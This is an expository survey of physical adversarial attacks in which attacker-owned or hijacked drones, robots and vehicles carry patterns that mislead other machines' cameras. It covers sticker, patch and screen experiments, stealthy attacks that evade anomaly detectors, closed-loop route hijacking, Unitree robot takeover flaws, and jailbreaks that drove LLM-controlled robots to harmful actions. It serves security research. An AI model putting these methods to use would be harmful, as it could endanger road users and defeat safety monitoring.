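# Attacker-controlled robots, drones and vehicles as physical adversarial examples

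## What the scenario is and where it comes from

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The classic case is a digital photograph that an image classifier misclassifies because of changes too slight for a person to notice. A physical adversarial example is an object, marking or signal in the world that has the same effect on a model through a camera or other sensor. Stickers on a stop sign are the textbook example. Physical adversarial examples matter for safety because cars, drones and robots use learned models to identify what is around them, and then act on the output.

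The object that misleads an autonomous machine can be a sticker, which stays in place and shows every passing car the same pattern, but it can also be another machine. A drone might carry the pattern, or a car might drive in a way that causes the car behind it to make a wrong inference. The *attacker system* is the robot, drone or vehicle that the adversary owns or has taken over and uses in this way. The *victim system* is the autonomous machine whose perception or decisions the adversary wants to corrupt.

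### The 2020 scenario

*Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020), released in December 2020, describes such an attack as something that malicious researchers could already have developed. The journal version (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2021) appeared in *Philosophies* the following month. Most of the paper is about "AI observatories", bodies that record AI failures and misuse so that regulators can learn from them, and the scenario takes up part of one paragraph. In it, malicious researchers working on self-driving vehicles or military systems build an AI system and optimise it to mislead, by physical means, a victim system that somebody else has deployed. The attacker's system manipulates the victim through its sensors, making it behave in ways that kill people and that its operators never intended. The paper calls the attacker's machine a "new advanced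 form of present-day physical adversarial examples".

A footnote defines an intelligent system as an AI that is technically feasible today and can observe, orient, decide and act on its own, but remains wholly subordinate to goals that humans set. In the scenario, therefore, people choose the target and the purpose, and the machine carries out the deception.

The paragraph doesn't specify a type of sensor or a manoeuvre, and it isn't based on an experiment. It is also vague about what the adversary knows. Aliman and colleagues refer back to an earlier deepfake scenario for this, in which the adversary has full access to the AI he designs and partial knowledge of a human target. That description doesn't cover the adversary's knowledge of the victim machine, although much of the attack's difficulty depends on it.

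They do give one reason for thinking that the use of a machine changes the problem. An adversarial example that another deployed system delivers might, they suggest, leave the attacker more degrees of freedom, and they recommend that security researchers explore exactly this case. (They also propose some countermeasures, among them legal minimum standards, security updates and checks for inconsistency between sensors.)

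### How the authors arrived at it

The scenario came from a procedure for imagining how real events could have gone worse. Psychologists call these imagined worse versions *downward counterfactuals*. Woo (2019), in *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*, had proposed searching for them systematically in the study of natural hazards. Records of past earthquakes or storms are often short compared with the time between extreme events, so they may not include the worst possibilities. Woo starts from events that happened and repeatedly asks how the losses could have been slightly greater.

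Aliman and colleagues adapted the idea loosely, adding their own steps. They first collected real cases of AI failure and misuse through keyword searches of articles from 2018 to 2020. They sorted the cases by whether people had caused the danger deliberately or by mistake, and by whether it arose before or after the system went into use, then grouped similar ones. For each case, they tried, within a time limit they had chosen, to think of a plausible worse version that would score at least 4 on a harm scale, where 1 means almost no harm, 4 a lethal outcome and 5 a threat to the existence of humanity. They dropped a large number of cases for which they could think of none. Eight groups remained, and separate researchers, who saw only the groups and not the first team's ideas, wrote short fictional narratives for each.

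One surviving group was benign security research, in which specialists build harmful AI to show that it is possible and to warn others. The real cases included deepfakes that evade deepfake detectors and a computer-generated academic article. The case closest to the later scenario was a demonstration that an attacker with a replica of a learned agent can manipulate the original agent's behaviour in a targeted way. The counterfactual step was to suppose that the same research was done with malicious intent.

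This origin limits what anyone can infer from the scenario. The filter selects for severity and considers likelihood only by requiring that the story be plausible, and the people who wrote the story also judged its plausibility and harm. Aliman and colleagues stress that the method cannot predict the future. Nobody can predict what future attackers will know, and a weakness that researchers have found may never attract an attacker, because the attack turns out to be slow or expensive or the target stops being interesting. Woo warns that an analyst can overfit to the historical record, and Aliman and colleagues respond by working with groups of cases instead of single incidents. This helps them avoid copying the quirks of one event, but only experiments can show whether the imagined attack would work.

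### Related ideas

Both halves of the scenario had been in print since 2018. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) surveyed threats that they thought plausible within five years. Yampolskiy was one of the 26 authors. They listed adversarial examples among the unresolved weaknesses of AI systems, which they distinguished from ordinary software flaws such as buffer overflows because a model can fail where a human never would. In one of their examples, an attacker makes self-driving cars crash by presenting them with adversarial examples. They also noted that if many robots run identical AI and meet the same stimulus, one attack could make them all fail at once.

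In a story in the same report, an attacker's cleaning robot, of the make that a ministry already uses, enters the ministry's garage at night, follows the resident robots into a lift and parks among them. It sweeps corridors and collects litter until it visually detects the finance minister, then drives towards her and explodes. The robot's ordinary appearance disguises a weapon, but the victim is a person, and the attacker does not try to corrupt another machine's perception. Aliman and colleagues in effect combine this robot with the adversarial example from the passage on cars.

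In *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, published the year after the scenario, Colledanchise (2021) distinguishes threats *to* robots, where the robot is the target, from threats *through* robots, where the attacker uses a robot's access to a building or a person to commit a crime. Accidental harm is a separate class. An attacker system that misleads a victim system is a threat to one robot through another, a combination Colledanchise does not discuss. His examples of threats through robots include a hospital robot fitted with a device for stealing data, and his threats to robots come from people on foot.

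Two of his examples nevertheless show how little the designers of a targeted robot can take for granted. In one, an arsonist replaces a building's fire extinguishers with printed pictures of them before setting it alight, so that the patrolling security robot reports nothing missing. A commercial image-recognition service labelled such a printout a fire extinguisher with 94 per cent confidence. In the other, thieves keep moving cardboard boxes into the path of a delivery robot until it has detoured into an alley, where they steal it. The delivery robot perceives the boxes correctly and avoids them as its makers intended, but it has no means of recognising that someone is arranging them.

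### From sensor to action

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings with cameras, radar, or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Perception software turns the sensor signals into a description of the surroundings, such as a stop sign 30 metres ahead and a cyclist to the right. If the machine has several sensors, the software usually combines their data into one estimate, which engineers call *sensor fusion*. Planning software then chooses a path, and control software converts the path into steering, braking or rotor speeds. In some newer designs, a single learned model, called an *end-to-end driving model*, converts camera images and navigation data directly into a planned path or control commands.

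An attack that enters through the sensors does harm only if the error changes what the system does. A car that misreads a stop sign in one video frame and reads it correctly in the next ten will probably still stop, so a high rate of perception errors does not necessarily mean a high rate of crashes.

The attacker's knowledge matters because the usual way to find an adversarial example is to calculate how the model's error changes as the input changes, which requires access to the model. In a *white-box* attack, the adversary has full access, including to the model's internal parameters. In a *grey-box* attack, the adversary has partial knowledge of the model, and in a *black-box* attack, none. An adversary without the model can still design the attack on a different model and hope that it also works on the target, which researchers call *transfer*. Transfer happens often enough to be useful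 to attackers. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, credit Szegedy and colleagues (2014) with showing that an image that misleads one model often misleads another. But transfer is far from reliable, so results from teams with full access are only weak evidence of what an outsider could do.

### The first physical examples

Until 2016, researchers studying adversarial examples for neural networks assumed that the attacker could feed data directly into the model. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples would still work in the physical world. They used full knowledge of Inception v3, a classifier trained on the large ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, to alter images. Their simplest method finds the direction of change that increases the model's error for each pixel, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount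 in its own direction. They printed the altered images next to the originals on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under normal indoor lighting, and ran the classifier on the photographs.

With the largest alteration they tried on paper, the classifier's top answer was right for 36.4 per cent of the altered pictures, against 79.8 per cent of the clean ones. Each condition used only about a hundred images. The team also showed a few printouts to a phone app that ran a different model and saw its answers change from right to wrong. This was an early physical demonstration that adversarial examples can transfer between models, but they reported no success rate.

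A more refined method gave a result that mattered more for later work. It adjusts the image in many small steps towards whichever category the model considers least likely. The classifier got only 1 per cent of the digital images right, but its accuracy rose to 60 per cent after the images were printed and photographed. Printing and photographing undid 72.2 per cent of these attacks, compared with 12.5 per cent of those made with the crude method. Kurakin and colleagues attributed this to the subtlety of the refined changes, which depend on exact pixel values that a printer and a camera do not preserve.

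The attacker's problem is therefore to find a change that works under many conditions at once. In general form, a physical attack looks for

$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim V}\Big[\, J\big(f(x_v(\delta)),\, y^{*}\big) \Big] \;+\; \lambda\, C(\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is whatever the attacker can change in the world, such as the pattern on a surface. A viewing condition $v$ is one combination of distance, angle, lighting and so on, drawn from the range $V$ of conditions the attacker expects. $x_v(\delta)$ is what the victim's sensor records under that condition, $f$ is the victim's model, and $y^{*}$ is the wrong output the attacker wants. The loss $J$ measures how far the model's output is from $y^{*}$, so a small loss means a successful attack. $C$ is a penalty for changes that are too large, too conspicuous or impossible to produce, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. An attacker who will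 accept any error maximises the distance from the correct output instead.

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, the average over viewing conditions. This averaging distinguishes the problem from the digital one. A camera on a moving car captures a sign from a different place in every frame, and the attacker cannot choose which frame the car will act on. A pattern optimized for a single picture would fit that picture perfectly but may fail from a slightly different position. Averaging over many conditions produces a pattern that fits any one picture less well but works tolerably in most conditions. Even when the average is good, the attack can fail at particular angles or distances, and the attacker can only guess the range $V$ of conditions the victim will encounter.

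Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied an objective of this kind to road signs. They approximated the range of viewing conditions with photographs of real signs from different distances and angles, and with artificial changes in brightness and position. They changed only the surface of the sign, because an attacker cannot alter the background that a moving camera will see, and made the changes look like graffiti or street art, which drivers are used to ignoring.

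Their best-known test used black and white stickers on a real stop sign to try to make a classifier label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. In the laboratory, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away, and the classifier gave the speed limit label every time. A second sticker design, which resembled graffiti lettering, succeeded in two-thirds of the photographs. For the field test, they fixed a phone to a car and filmed while driving towards the sign at up to 20 mph. They checked every tenth frame, and the classifier gave the speed limit label in 84.8 per cent of them. It labelled an unaltered stop sign correctly in every frame. The high error rate is more worrying than a few isolated errors because Eykholt and colleagues expected a real car to take a majority vote over several frames.

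The test conditions differed from those a real car would face. The attack was white-box, against classifiers that the researchers had built themselves, and the one in the stop-sign test distinguished 17 kinds of American sign. The researchers also cropped each image by hand, so the classifier always received a neat picture of the sign. When they cropped more loosely, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer about 70 per cent of the time. A car must first find the sign in a whole street scene, which is a task for an object detector, and the study did not cover object detectors. The phone only recorded, and no vehicle acted on the misread sign, so the experiment measured only errors in perception.

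The stickers suited one sign, but an *adversarial patch* is more portable. It is a visible pattern, on paper or on a screen, optimised to change a model's output wherever it appears in the image, so an attacker can put it on a drone or on the back of a vehicle.

### What does not count

Eykholt and colleagues assumed an attacker who has no control over the car's own systems but can alter the objects the car depends on. The same assumption limits the subject to *physical adversarial attacks*, which reach the victim's model through its sensors by changing its physical surroundings. Breaking into the victim's computer or sending it false messages over a network is a different kind of attack and calls for different defences. Passwords, encryption and software patches do not protect against a misleading object in plain view. Colledanchise similarly distinguishes attacks on a robot's behaviour,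 which leave its hardware and software intact, from malware and tampering.

Some cases take some thought to classify. In one of his examples, a repairer hides a backdoor in the camera of a domestic robot. This falls outside the scenario because the attack works on the equipment and the data behind the lens. *Sensor spoofing* falls inside because a false physical signal, such as light that a range sensor registers as an echo, arrives through the sensor, even though no solid object is there. Aliman and colleagues describe a related scenario in which attackers with grey-box knowledge exploit undisclosed flaws in self-driving and cooperative vehicles to cause fatal accidents. That would qualify if the flaw were in how the car interprets camera images, but not if the attack relied on a forged message from another car.

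The preparation can still involve hacking. For example, an adversary might take over a stranger's delivery drone and fly it in front of a car to confuse the car's cameras. Taking over the drone is an ordinary computer attack, but using it to confuse the car is a physical adversarial attack, because only light reaches the car.

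## How control of a mobile system changes a physical attack

Aliman and colleagues suggested that delivering an adversarial example by machine might give an attacker "more degrees of freedom", but they did not say which. Such a machine could differ from a sticker on a road sign in how long, and from what distance and angle, the victim views the pattern. It could also differ in whether the attacker can switch the pattern on and off, observe the victim, and correct a failing attack.

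### Five differences from a sticker

Suppose a car's camera can read a sign from 50 metres away and the car approaches at 15 metres per second. The sign is in view for 3.3 seconds, and at 20 frames per second the camera records about 67 frames of it. If an attacker's vehicle stays ahead of the car for two minutes, the camera records 2,400 frames, or 36 times as many.

The real gain is smaller than that ratio because consecutive frames are nearly identical. A pattern that fails in one will usually fail in the next, so 2,400 frames amount to far fewer than 2,400 separate attempts. Extra time also doesn't help some attacks. A car decides whether to stop at a sign during the few seconds of its approach, and Eykholt and colleagues' stickers already caused errors during such an approach. Extra time matters more when harm builds up gradually, as when a car drifts out of its lane. In *What Breaks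 Embodied AI Security*, a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that small perception errors can grow as they feed into planning and movement, which in turn affect what the machine perceives next. They add that perception software rarely passes its uncertainty on to the planner, so a machine may commit to an action when it should slow down and look again.

The choice of distance and angle has a clearer benefit. As the car drives from 50 metres to 5 metres from the sign, the sign's width in the image grows tenfold, and the pattern has to work at all those sizes. A vehicle that keeps between 18 and 22 metres ahead varies in apparent width by only about 22 per cent. The general formula for a physical attack averages over a range $V$ of viewing conditions, and an attacker who can hold a position can choose a narrower range $V'$ within it. Leaving out the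 penalty term,

$$\min_{V' \subseteq V}\;\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim V'}\Big[J\big(f(x_v(\delta)),y^{*}\big)\Big]\;\le\;\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim V}\Big[J\big(f(x_v(\delta)),y^{*}\big)\Big]$$

The inequality holds because the attacker can always keep the whole range, so the option of narrowing it cannot make the attack worse, and in practice narrowing should usually help. But the attacker controls only part of what $V$ describes. Sunlight, rain and the exposure setting of the victim's camera still vary, and the benefit disappears when the attacker's vehicle falls out of position.

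The ability to switch a pattern on and off is a weaker argument for mobility, because it comes from using a screen or lamp, which could also be fixed at the roadside. An attacker can keep either one dark until the chosen victim arrives, whereas a sticker is always on display. A drone with a printed pattern can hide it only by turning or flying away. A pattern that appears suddenly may attract attention, since software that compares successive frames can flag an abrupt change.

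A drone or car can record the victim's speed, braking and steering for as long as they travel together. A sticker has no sensors, and a camera hidden near a stickered sign would have only about three seconds to watch each car. An attacker with no copy of the victim's model has little other evidence of whether the attack is working, but these recordings are weak evidence. The victim may have braked because of a pedestrian, not the pattern, or it may have misread the scene without yet doing anything unusual.

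To correct a failing attack, the attacker needs the other four freedoms: time for another attempt, a suitable position, a stimulus that can change and some observation to indicate what to change. If each attempt takes two seconds to show an effect, the attacker can make 60 attempts in two minutes but only one during the approach to a sign. A drone that carries a printed patch and no camera gives the attacker little more ability to make corrections than a sticker does. Aliman and colleagues' suggestion therefore holds with little qualification for time and viewpoint, which come from movement itself. Whether it holds for the other freedoms depends on the machine's equipment.

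### The closed loop

An attack that combines all five is a *closed-loop attack*. The attacker system repeatedly observes what the victim does, compares it with the reaction the attacker intended, and adjusts the pattern, the signal or its own position to reduce the difference. A thermostat controls room temperature in the same way. JackZebra, an attack from a moving platform, uses such a loop, and a robot that lures another into a trap can use one to adjust its own movement. A sticker is an *open-loop* attack, because the attacker fixes the pattern in advance and it does not change in response to the victim.

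Feedback lets the attacker start with imperfect knowledge of the victim. A pattern designed on a different model may push the victim's steering too weakly, but an attacker who can measure the shortfall can compensate for it without obtaining the victim's model. This reduces the dependence on transfer but doesn't remove it, because at least one available pattern must cause a reaction the attacker can measure. Delay also causes problems, because the victim's situation may have changed by the time a correction takes effect.

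When the victim is a self-driving car, its own control loop continually measures its position in the lane and corrects any departure, including one the attacker caused. The attacker must therefore either cause harm before the car can correct the departure or keep the car's sensors from detecting it.

### When an attack can be both effective and stealthy

In *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) considered a machine that controls itself partly through camera images and runs an *anomaly detector*, software that raises an alarm when sensor readings do not fit normal operation. They proved conditions under which an attacker can drive the machine into an unsafe state while remaining hidden from every possible detector.

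Their definition of stealth compares two rates. A detector's true detection rate is the probability that it raises an alarm during an attack, and its false alarm rate is the probability that it does so in normal operation. For a detector that guesses at random, the two are equal. An attack is *ε-stealthy* if no detector's true detection rate exceeds its false alarm rate by more than ε, at any time after the attack begins. With ε at 0.02, for example, a detector with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would detect the attack at most 7 per cent of the time. Khazraei and colleagues show that an attack meets this standard if

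$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\;\le\;\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon^{2}}$$

where $P$ is the probability distribution of the sensor record in normal operation, $Q$ is the distribution under attack, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $Q$ departs from $P$. The attack is *effective* if the machine's state moves at least a chosen distance α from where it should be.

The assumptions heavily favour the attacker, who knows how the machine moves in response to commands, knows its architecture and has enough computing power to plan ahead. The attacker can also replace the camera images and, where necessary, other sensor readings, but need not know the perception network or the statistics of the sensor noise. Khazraei and colleagues assume that the victim's controller works well, so that without an attack the machine returns quickly to its target state after a disturbance. They also require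 the equations of motion and the controller to be smooth enough that small changes have limited effects.

The idea is easiest to follow for a machine with linear dynamics. Let $x_t$ be its true state at time $t$ during the attack, such as its position and heading relative to the lane. The controller's command is $u_t$ and random disturbance is $w_t$. The attacker subtracts an offset $s_t$ from the state that the sensors convey, so that the controller receives readings of a false state $e_t = x_t - s_t$. Suppose the offset evolves as the machine itself would without any control:

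$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = A s_t$$

Here, $A$ describes how the machine's state changes on its own and $B$ describes the effect of commands. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$e_{t+1} = A e_t + B u_t + w_t$$

This equation also governs the machine in normal operation. The controller chooses $u_t$ from readings of the false state $e_t$, so it keeps $e_t$ close to the target, and the detector receives readings that look almost normal. The true state is $x_t = e_t + s_t$. If the offset $s_t$ grows, the machine moves away from its target by the same amount, and the controller receives no sign of the error.

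The attack works only if the victim is unstable without control, because otherwise the offset does not grow. A pendulum balanced upright is unstable in this way, since any small tilt becomes a larger one. The faster the machine diverges without control, the sooner the attack drives it into an unsafe state. When the attack begins, the false state jumps slightly away from the true one, and this jump is the main trace that a detector could find. A controller that corrects disturbances quickly also erases this trace quickly, so for the nonlinear systems in the theorem, better control in normal operation makes a stealthy attack easier. Worse perception can make stealth harder to guarantee, but Khazraei and colleagues point out that it also degrades control when nobody is attacking.

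If a machine has nonlinear dynamics, the attacker must know roughly what state it is in. With a nearly exact estimate of that state, the attack can be almost perfectly stealthy. Without an estimate, the guarantee of stealth weakens the further the attack pushes the machine from its target. The attacker does not need an estimate for a linear machine because, as the equations above show, the offset depends only on its own previous value.

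Khazraei and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated pendulum and a simulated car. The car drove at 25 metres per second and kept its lane using camera images and a heading sensor. In 1,000 runs, two standard detectors with 5 per cent false alarm rates raised alarms no more often after the attack started than before, although the attack steered the car to one side. The car drifts sideways at a steady rate rather than an accelerating one, so the distance it drifts depends on how long the attack is in view. At 25 metres per second, an undetected heading error of about 0.06 degrees, as in the simulation, moves a car sideways by 2.5 centimetres every second. The car would drift 8 centimetres in the 3.3 seconds that a sign is in view, and 3 metres in two minutes.

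None of this shows that a vehicle ahead could produce such a drift. Khazraei and colleagues write that physical spoofing may not be able to deliver the images their attack needs, so the attacker would have to alter them inside the system, for instance in the camera's software. That would be a computer intrusion, not a physical adversarial attack. In the car simulation, they shifted the whole camera image and altered the heading reading to match. A pattern on another vehicle covers only part of the image and doesn't affect the heading sensor, so the guarantee of stealth doesn't apply to an outside attacker. The theorems prove that suitable false images exist but don't give a general way to compute them. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a machine that fails to meet them may still be vulnerable. Khazraei and colleagues state that machines that are stable without control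 can resist such attacks, but they leave the formal analysis to later work.

### What mobility costs

The attack has these advantages only while the attacker stays in position. In two minutes at 15 metres per second, the victim travels 1.8 kilometres and may turn off, change lanes or overtake. Another car can pull into the gap and block the view. Once the attack begins to work, the victim may also move less predictably, which makes it harder for the attacker to stay in position. If the attacker's vehicle is directly ahead, the victim may hit it first.

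An attacker's vehicle has to be near the victim's car during the attack, whereas a person who puts up a sticker can be far away when the car passes it. The 2,400 frames in which the victim's camera records the pattern also show the vehicle carrying it, so if the car stores them, investigators have two minutes of evidence. Other drivers and roadside cameras may have recorded the vehicle too. A drone has no driver to identify, but someone bought it or left traces by controlling it.

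The attacker must also estimate the victim's state from outside. Distance, speed and direction are fairly easy to measure from a nearby vehicle, but the victim's planned path and the output of its anomaly detector are hidden. In the pendulum simulation, the attack became easier to detect as the error in the attacker's estimate grew, even though that attacker could read the pendulum's own sensors, which an attacker in another vehicle has to replace with sensors of its own.

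### Owning a machine and taking one over

Aliman and colleagues describe a scenario involving systems under the attacker's control, which could be bought or stolen, but their recommendations refer only to "self-owned" systems. Bought and stolen systems differ in cost and in what the attacker can do with them.

An attacker who owns the machine can add a screen or a lamp, change its software and rehearse in private. If it is the same model as the victim, the attacker can also test on it, which may turn a black-box attack into a grey-box one. But the purchase costs money and may lead back to the buyer. An attacker who takes over somebody else's machine avoids the purchase, and the evidence at the scene points first to the innocent owner. The machine may already belong where the victim works, so nobody wonders why it is there. But the attacker usually has to use the equipment already on board,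 which may limit the attack to the machine's movements and built-in lights. The owner may also notice and switch the machine off, or the manufacturer may fix the flaw that allowed the takeover. Ma and colleagues observe that manipulated surroundings can remain effective after the victim's software has been updated. However, an update to the hijacked machine can leave the attacker without a way to deliver the attack.

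Security researchers have documented several ways to take control of commercial robots made by Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer of four-legged and humanoid robots. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), the company's Go1 robot dog contained an undocumented remote-access service that let outsiders locate the robots, watch live video from those online, and in some cases take full control. CyberInsider's *Remote Access Backdoor Discovered in Chinese Robot Dog Unitree Go1* reports that the researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, identified 1,919 robots that had connected to the service. According to the security advisory *CVE-2025-2894*, Unitree revoked the credential that allowed remote control two days after receiving the vulnerability report. The public vulnerability listing advised owners to disable the service.

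In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a more serious flaw that gave an attacker within wireless range complete control of Unitree's Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* adds that one compromised robot could automatically compromise others nearby, so an attacker might gain control of several robots from a single intrusion. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had fixed most of the reported problems and would soon release an update (Pandaily, *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent*, 2025).

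In August 2026, a researcher named Laflamme disclosed two further flaws in the G1 EDU, a version of the G1 humanoid, that each let outsiders run their own software on the robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that in July Unitree had closed one route an attacker could use to reach other people's robots. At the time of the disclosure, however, no firmware version was confirmed to fix either flaw.

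Khazraei and colleagues cite older cases in which people installed their own software on systems in Hyundai and Tesla vehicles. They use these cases to show how an attacker with access to a car's software might tamper with its camera images. The same kind of access might also help someone use a car to attack another vehicle.

An attacker may not need a software flaw to influence a robot that takes instructions through a large language model. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of such robots, describes tests by Robey and colleagues on robots including the wheeled Clearpath Jackal and the Unitree Go2. The testers overcame the language models' restrictions and got the robots to carry out harmful actions. An attacker can influence what the robot does this way, but may not get the precise control of position that a closed-loop attack requires.

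In the Unitree cases, the reported dangers are surveillance, takeover and, for the September flaw, spread from robot to robot. The disclosures show that an attacker could acquire a suitable machine without buying one, but they are not evidence that anyone has used a hijacked robot to mislead another machine's sensors.

Security analysts may also miss the connection between hijacking one robot and using it to mislead another. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) maps the threats to a robot controlled through a language model. It covers both network intrusion and manipulated surroundings, such as adversarial patches and projected light, and allows for an attacker who combines them, but it considers only a single robot. Separate analyses of two robots would cover the intrusion into the first and the pattern that misleads the second, but might not identify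 the first robot as the source of the second's error.

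## Patterns carried or displayed by an attacker's drone or vehicle

The most direct way to use a drone or vehicle against another machine's camera is to have it carry an adversarial patch into view. Researchers have tried this with printed boards on a small drone, a screen on a robot car and, in simulation, a display on the back of a full-size car. The experiments differ mainly in how much control the attacker gains over the victim's movement and how much the attacker must know to gain it.

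### A drone that carries printed patches

In *Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) targeted a palm-sized drone that follows a person. The drone runs PULP-Frontnet, a publicly available neural network that uses each small greyscale camera image to estimate the person's distance, horizontal and vertical position, and the direction they are facing. The drone's controller uses these estimates to work out where to fly next so that the person stays in the centre of the picture.

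Because the controller relies on this estimate, an error in it changes the flight path. If a patch makes the network place a person who is straight ahead a metre to the left, the controller moves the victim drone left to bring the person back to the centre. A patch on a wall would then shift in the image, and its effect would probably fade, but a second drone carrying the patch can keep it in the same part of the image. The error then persists and the victim drone keeps flying left. The attacker can steer it by changing the false position.

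The effect of a patch depends on its printed pattern, its place in the image and its apparent size. An older method optimised the pattern for random positions, but a flying attacker controls the position, so Hanfeld and colleagues optimised both together. For each false position they wanted the network to output, they searched for a pattern, a place in the image and a size that brought the output closest to it on average across thousands of stored images. The result is a picture to print and a set of positions for the attacker to hold relative to the victim.

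Such a search can settle on a mediocre position because every small change makes the result worse, even though a very different position would be better. Adding trials from random starting positions reduced the average error by 42 per cent compared with the simple joint search, but took about 30 times as long to compute. Both methods did better than optimising patterns for random positions. For these comparisons, software inserted the patch into stored images.

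A second paper by Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), extended the method to several patches and tested it in flight. A drone can carry up to four patches on the sides of a box and turn to show the one it needs. On stored images, three patches gave clearly better control than one, but five were little better than three. Some false positions remained hard to produce, especially those well above or below the victim, because the network's training images contained few people there.

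The second paper also includes a small test of whether patches transfer between versions of a network. The drone's processor runs a version with rounded parameters, which takes less memory. With one search method, patches made for the unrounded version had four times as much error on the rounded version as patches made specifically for it. With the simple joint search, the difference was only about 13 per cent. How much a slight change to a network weakens a patch can therefore depend on how the attacker designed the patch.

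For the flights, the team printed two patches and tried to make the victim follow a smooth curve from side to side, within half a metre of a central line. The victim's average distance from this curve was 0.57 metres with a person and no attacker (the baseline), 0.47 metres with the attacker and no person, and 0.34 metres with both.

The lowest figure overstates how well the attack worked. Hanfeld and colleagues report that in the second half of that flight the person drew the victim away from the attacker and happened to take a path that brought it closer to the intended curve. The flight without a person is a cleaner test. In that flight the attack improved on the baseline by only 0.10 metres, while the distance varied within each flight with a standard deviation of about 0.24 metres. An average error of 0.47 metres is also large for a curve only a metre wide. The team explain that air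 resistance on the board kept the attacker from flying fast. They did not fly an attacker with a blank board, so the effect of the pattern can't be separated from that of an unfamiliar object in view.

The flights in both papers support the claim that a drone carrying a patch can distract another drone from the person it is following. This is weaker than full control over the victim, which both papers describe as the goal.

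Even this attack required white-box access to the victim's model. To put the patch in the right part of the image, the team needed the optical properties of the victim's camera and the victim's position and orientation at each moment. They also used the victim's rule for turning an estimate of the person's position into the next point to fly to. A laboratory that owns both drones has all of this information, but an attacker who meets a stranger's drone would have to obtain or estimate it.

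### A screen on a moving vehicle

Unlike a printed board, a screen can change its pattern as the vehicles move. Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, mounted a seven-inch screen on the side of a small robot car to attack a second robot car, which detected traffic signs with its camera. In one test scenario, the two cars approach an intersection on crossing roads. In another, the attacker wants to merge into the victim's lane. The signs give the victim priority, and the attacker tries to make the victim's detector report a stop sign so that the victim lets the attacker go first.

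The pattern appears on the attacker's car rather than on the sign. It works because the detector's output for one region of the image also depends on other regions. As the cars move, different regions influence the detector most, so the attack uses separate patterns optimised for near, middle and far distances. The attacker's car measures the victim's position with lidar and selects the pattern to match. The attack therefore adapts to the victim's position, but not to whether the victim has misread the sign.

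Colours on a screen look different through a camera, so the team photographed test images on the screen, trained a small network to predict the change, and accounted for it when optimising the patterns. A car might also check camera detections against its lidar, which would find nothing solid if a false stop sign appeared in empty air. The optimisation therefore favoured patterns that made the false sign appear exactly where the real sign stood.

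The attack was white-box, against a detector that the team had trained on about 1,800 images. They counted the frames in which the detector reported a stop sign in place of the real sign. In surroundings like those used to design the patterns, switching between patterns caused this error in 28.8 per cent of frames for a "go straight" sign, compared with 22.0 per cent for a single unchanging pattern, and in 47.5 per cent for a turn sign, compared with 32.8 per cent. Switching made almost no difference for a pedestrian sign (41.0 per cent compared with 40.8 per cent).

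The switching patterns succeeded in only 4 to 5 per cent of frames against backgrounds that the team had not used in the design. That is four or five out of nearly a hundred frames for each sign, too few to rank the methods, and the single pattern did slightly better for the pedestrian sign. The drop suggests that the patterns depended heavily on the laboratory background. An attacker waiting at a chosen intersection could photograph it in advance, but one following a victim through a city would constantly meet new backgrounds.

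These rates measure how often frames were misread, not how often the victim stopped. Chahe and colleagues say the attack is meant to change the victim's decisions, and a later version of the paper illustrates this with frames from a run in which the victim mistakes a pedestrian sign for a stop sign, next to frames from a normal run. However, *Dynamic Deception* (2026), which puts the patches on the T-shirts of pedestrians who walk alongside a car, found several cases where the model frequently reported a stop sign but the car did not stop. The paper leaves the reason to future work.

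### A lead car that reacts to the car behind

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents JackZebra, an attack that aims to control the victim's whole journey. A car with a display on its back drives in front of the victim, which is meant to keep driving smoothly and legally but arrive at a place the attacker has chosen. The paper suggests a robotaxi passenger in an unfamiliar city or a vehicle transporting cash as possible targets.

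The attack targeted two end-to-end driving research models, SimLingo and TCP (Trajectory-guided Control Prediction). SimLingo builds on a model that processes both images and language, while TCP is a smaller neural network without a language component. Each outputs its planned path as a series of points, so a pattern that bends this path to the left turns the car left.

Before the attack, Sun and colleagues prepare a small set of patterns from images and map data of the roads. Each pattern is meant to make the model steer straight on, or gently or sharply to one side. The optimisation alternates between changing the background and navigation data, within limits, to make the pattern fail, and changing the pattern so that it still works. This is meant to produce a pattern that tolerates changes in light, weather and traffic, and that overcomes the navigation data, which direct the model along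 the original route at a junction.

During the drive, the attacker's car adjusts its pattern in a closed loop. A rear camera measures the victim's distance and sideways offset, and satellite positioning locates the attacker's car on the hostile route. From this, the software estimates whether the victim is off that route and whether it is pointing the right way, then displays the pattern that should steer it back. If the victim turns too little, the software selects a stronger pattern. At red lights and stop signs, the attacker's car stops and turns the pattern off so that the victim stops as it normally would.

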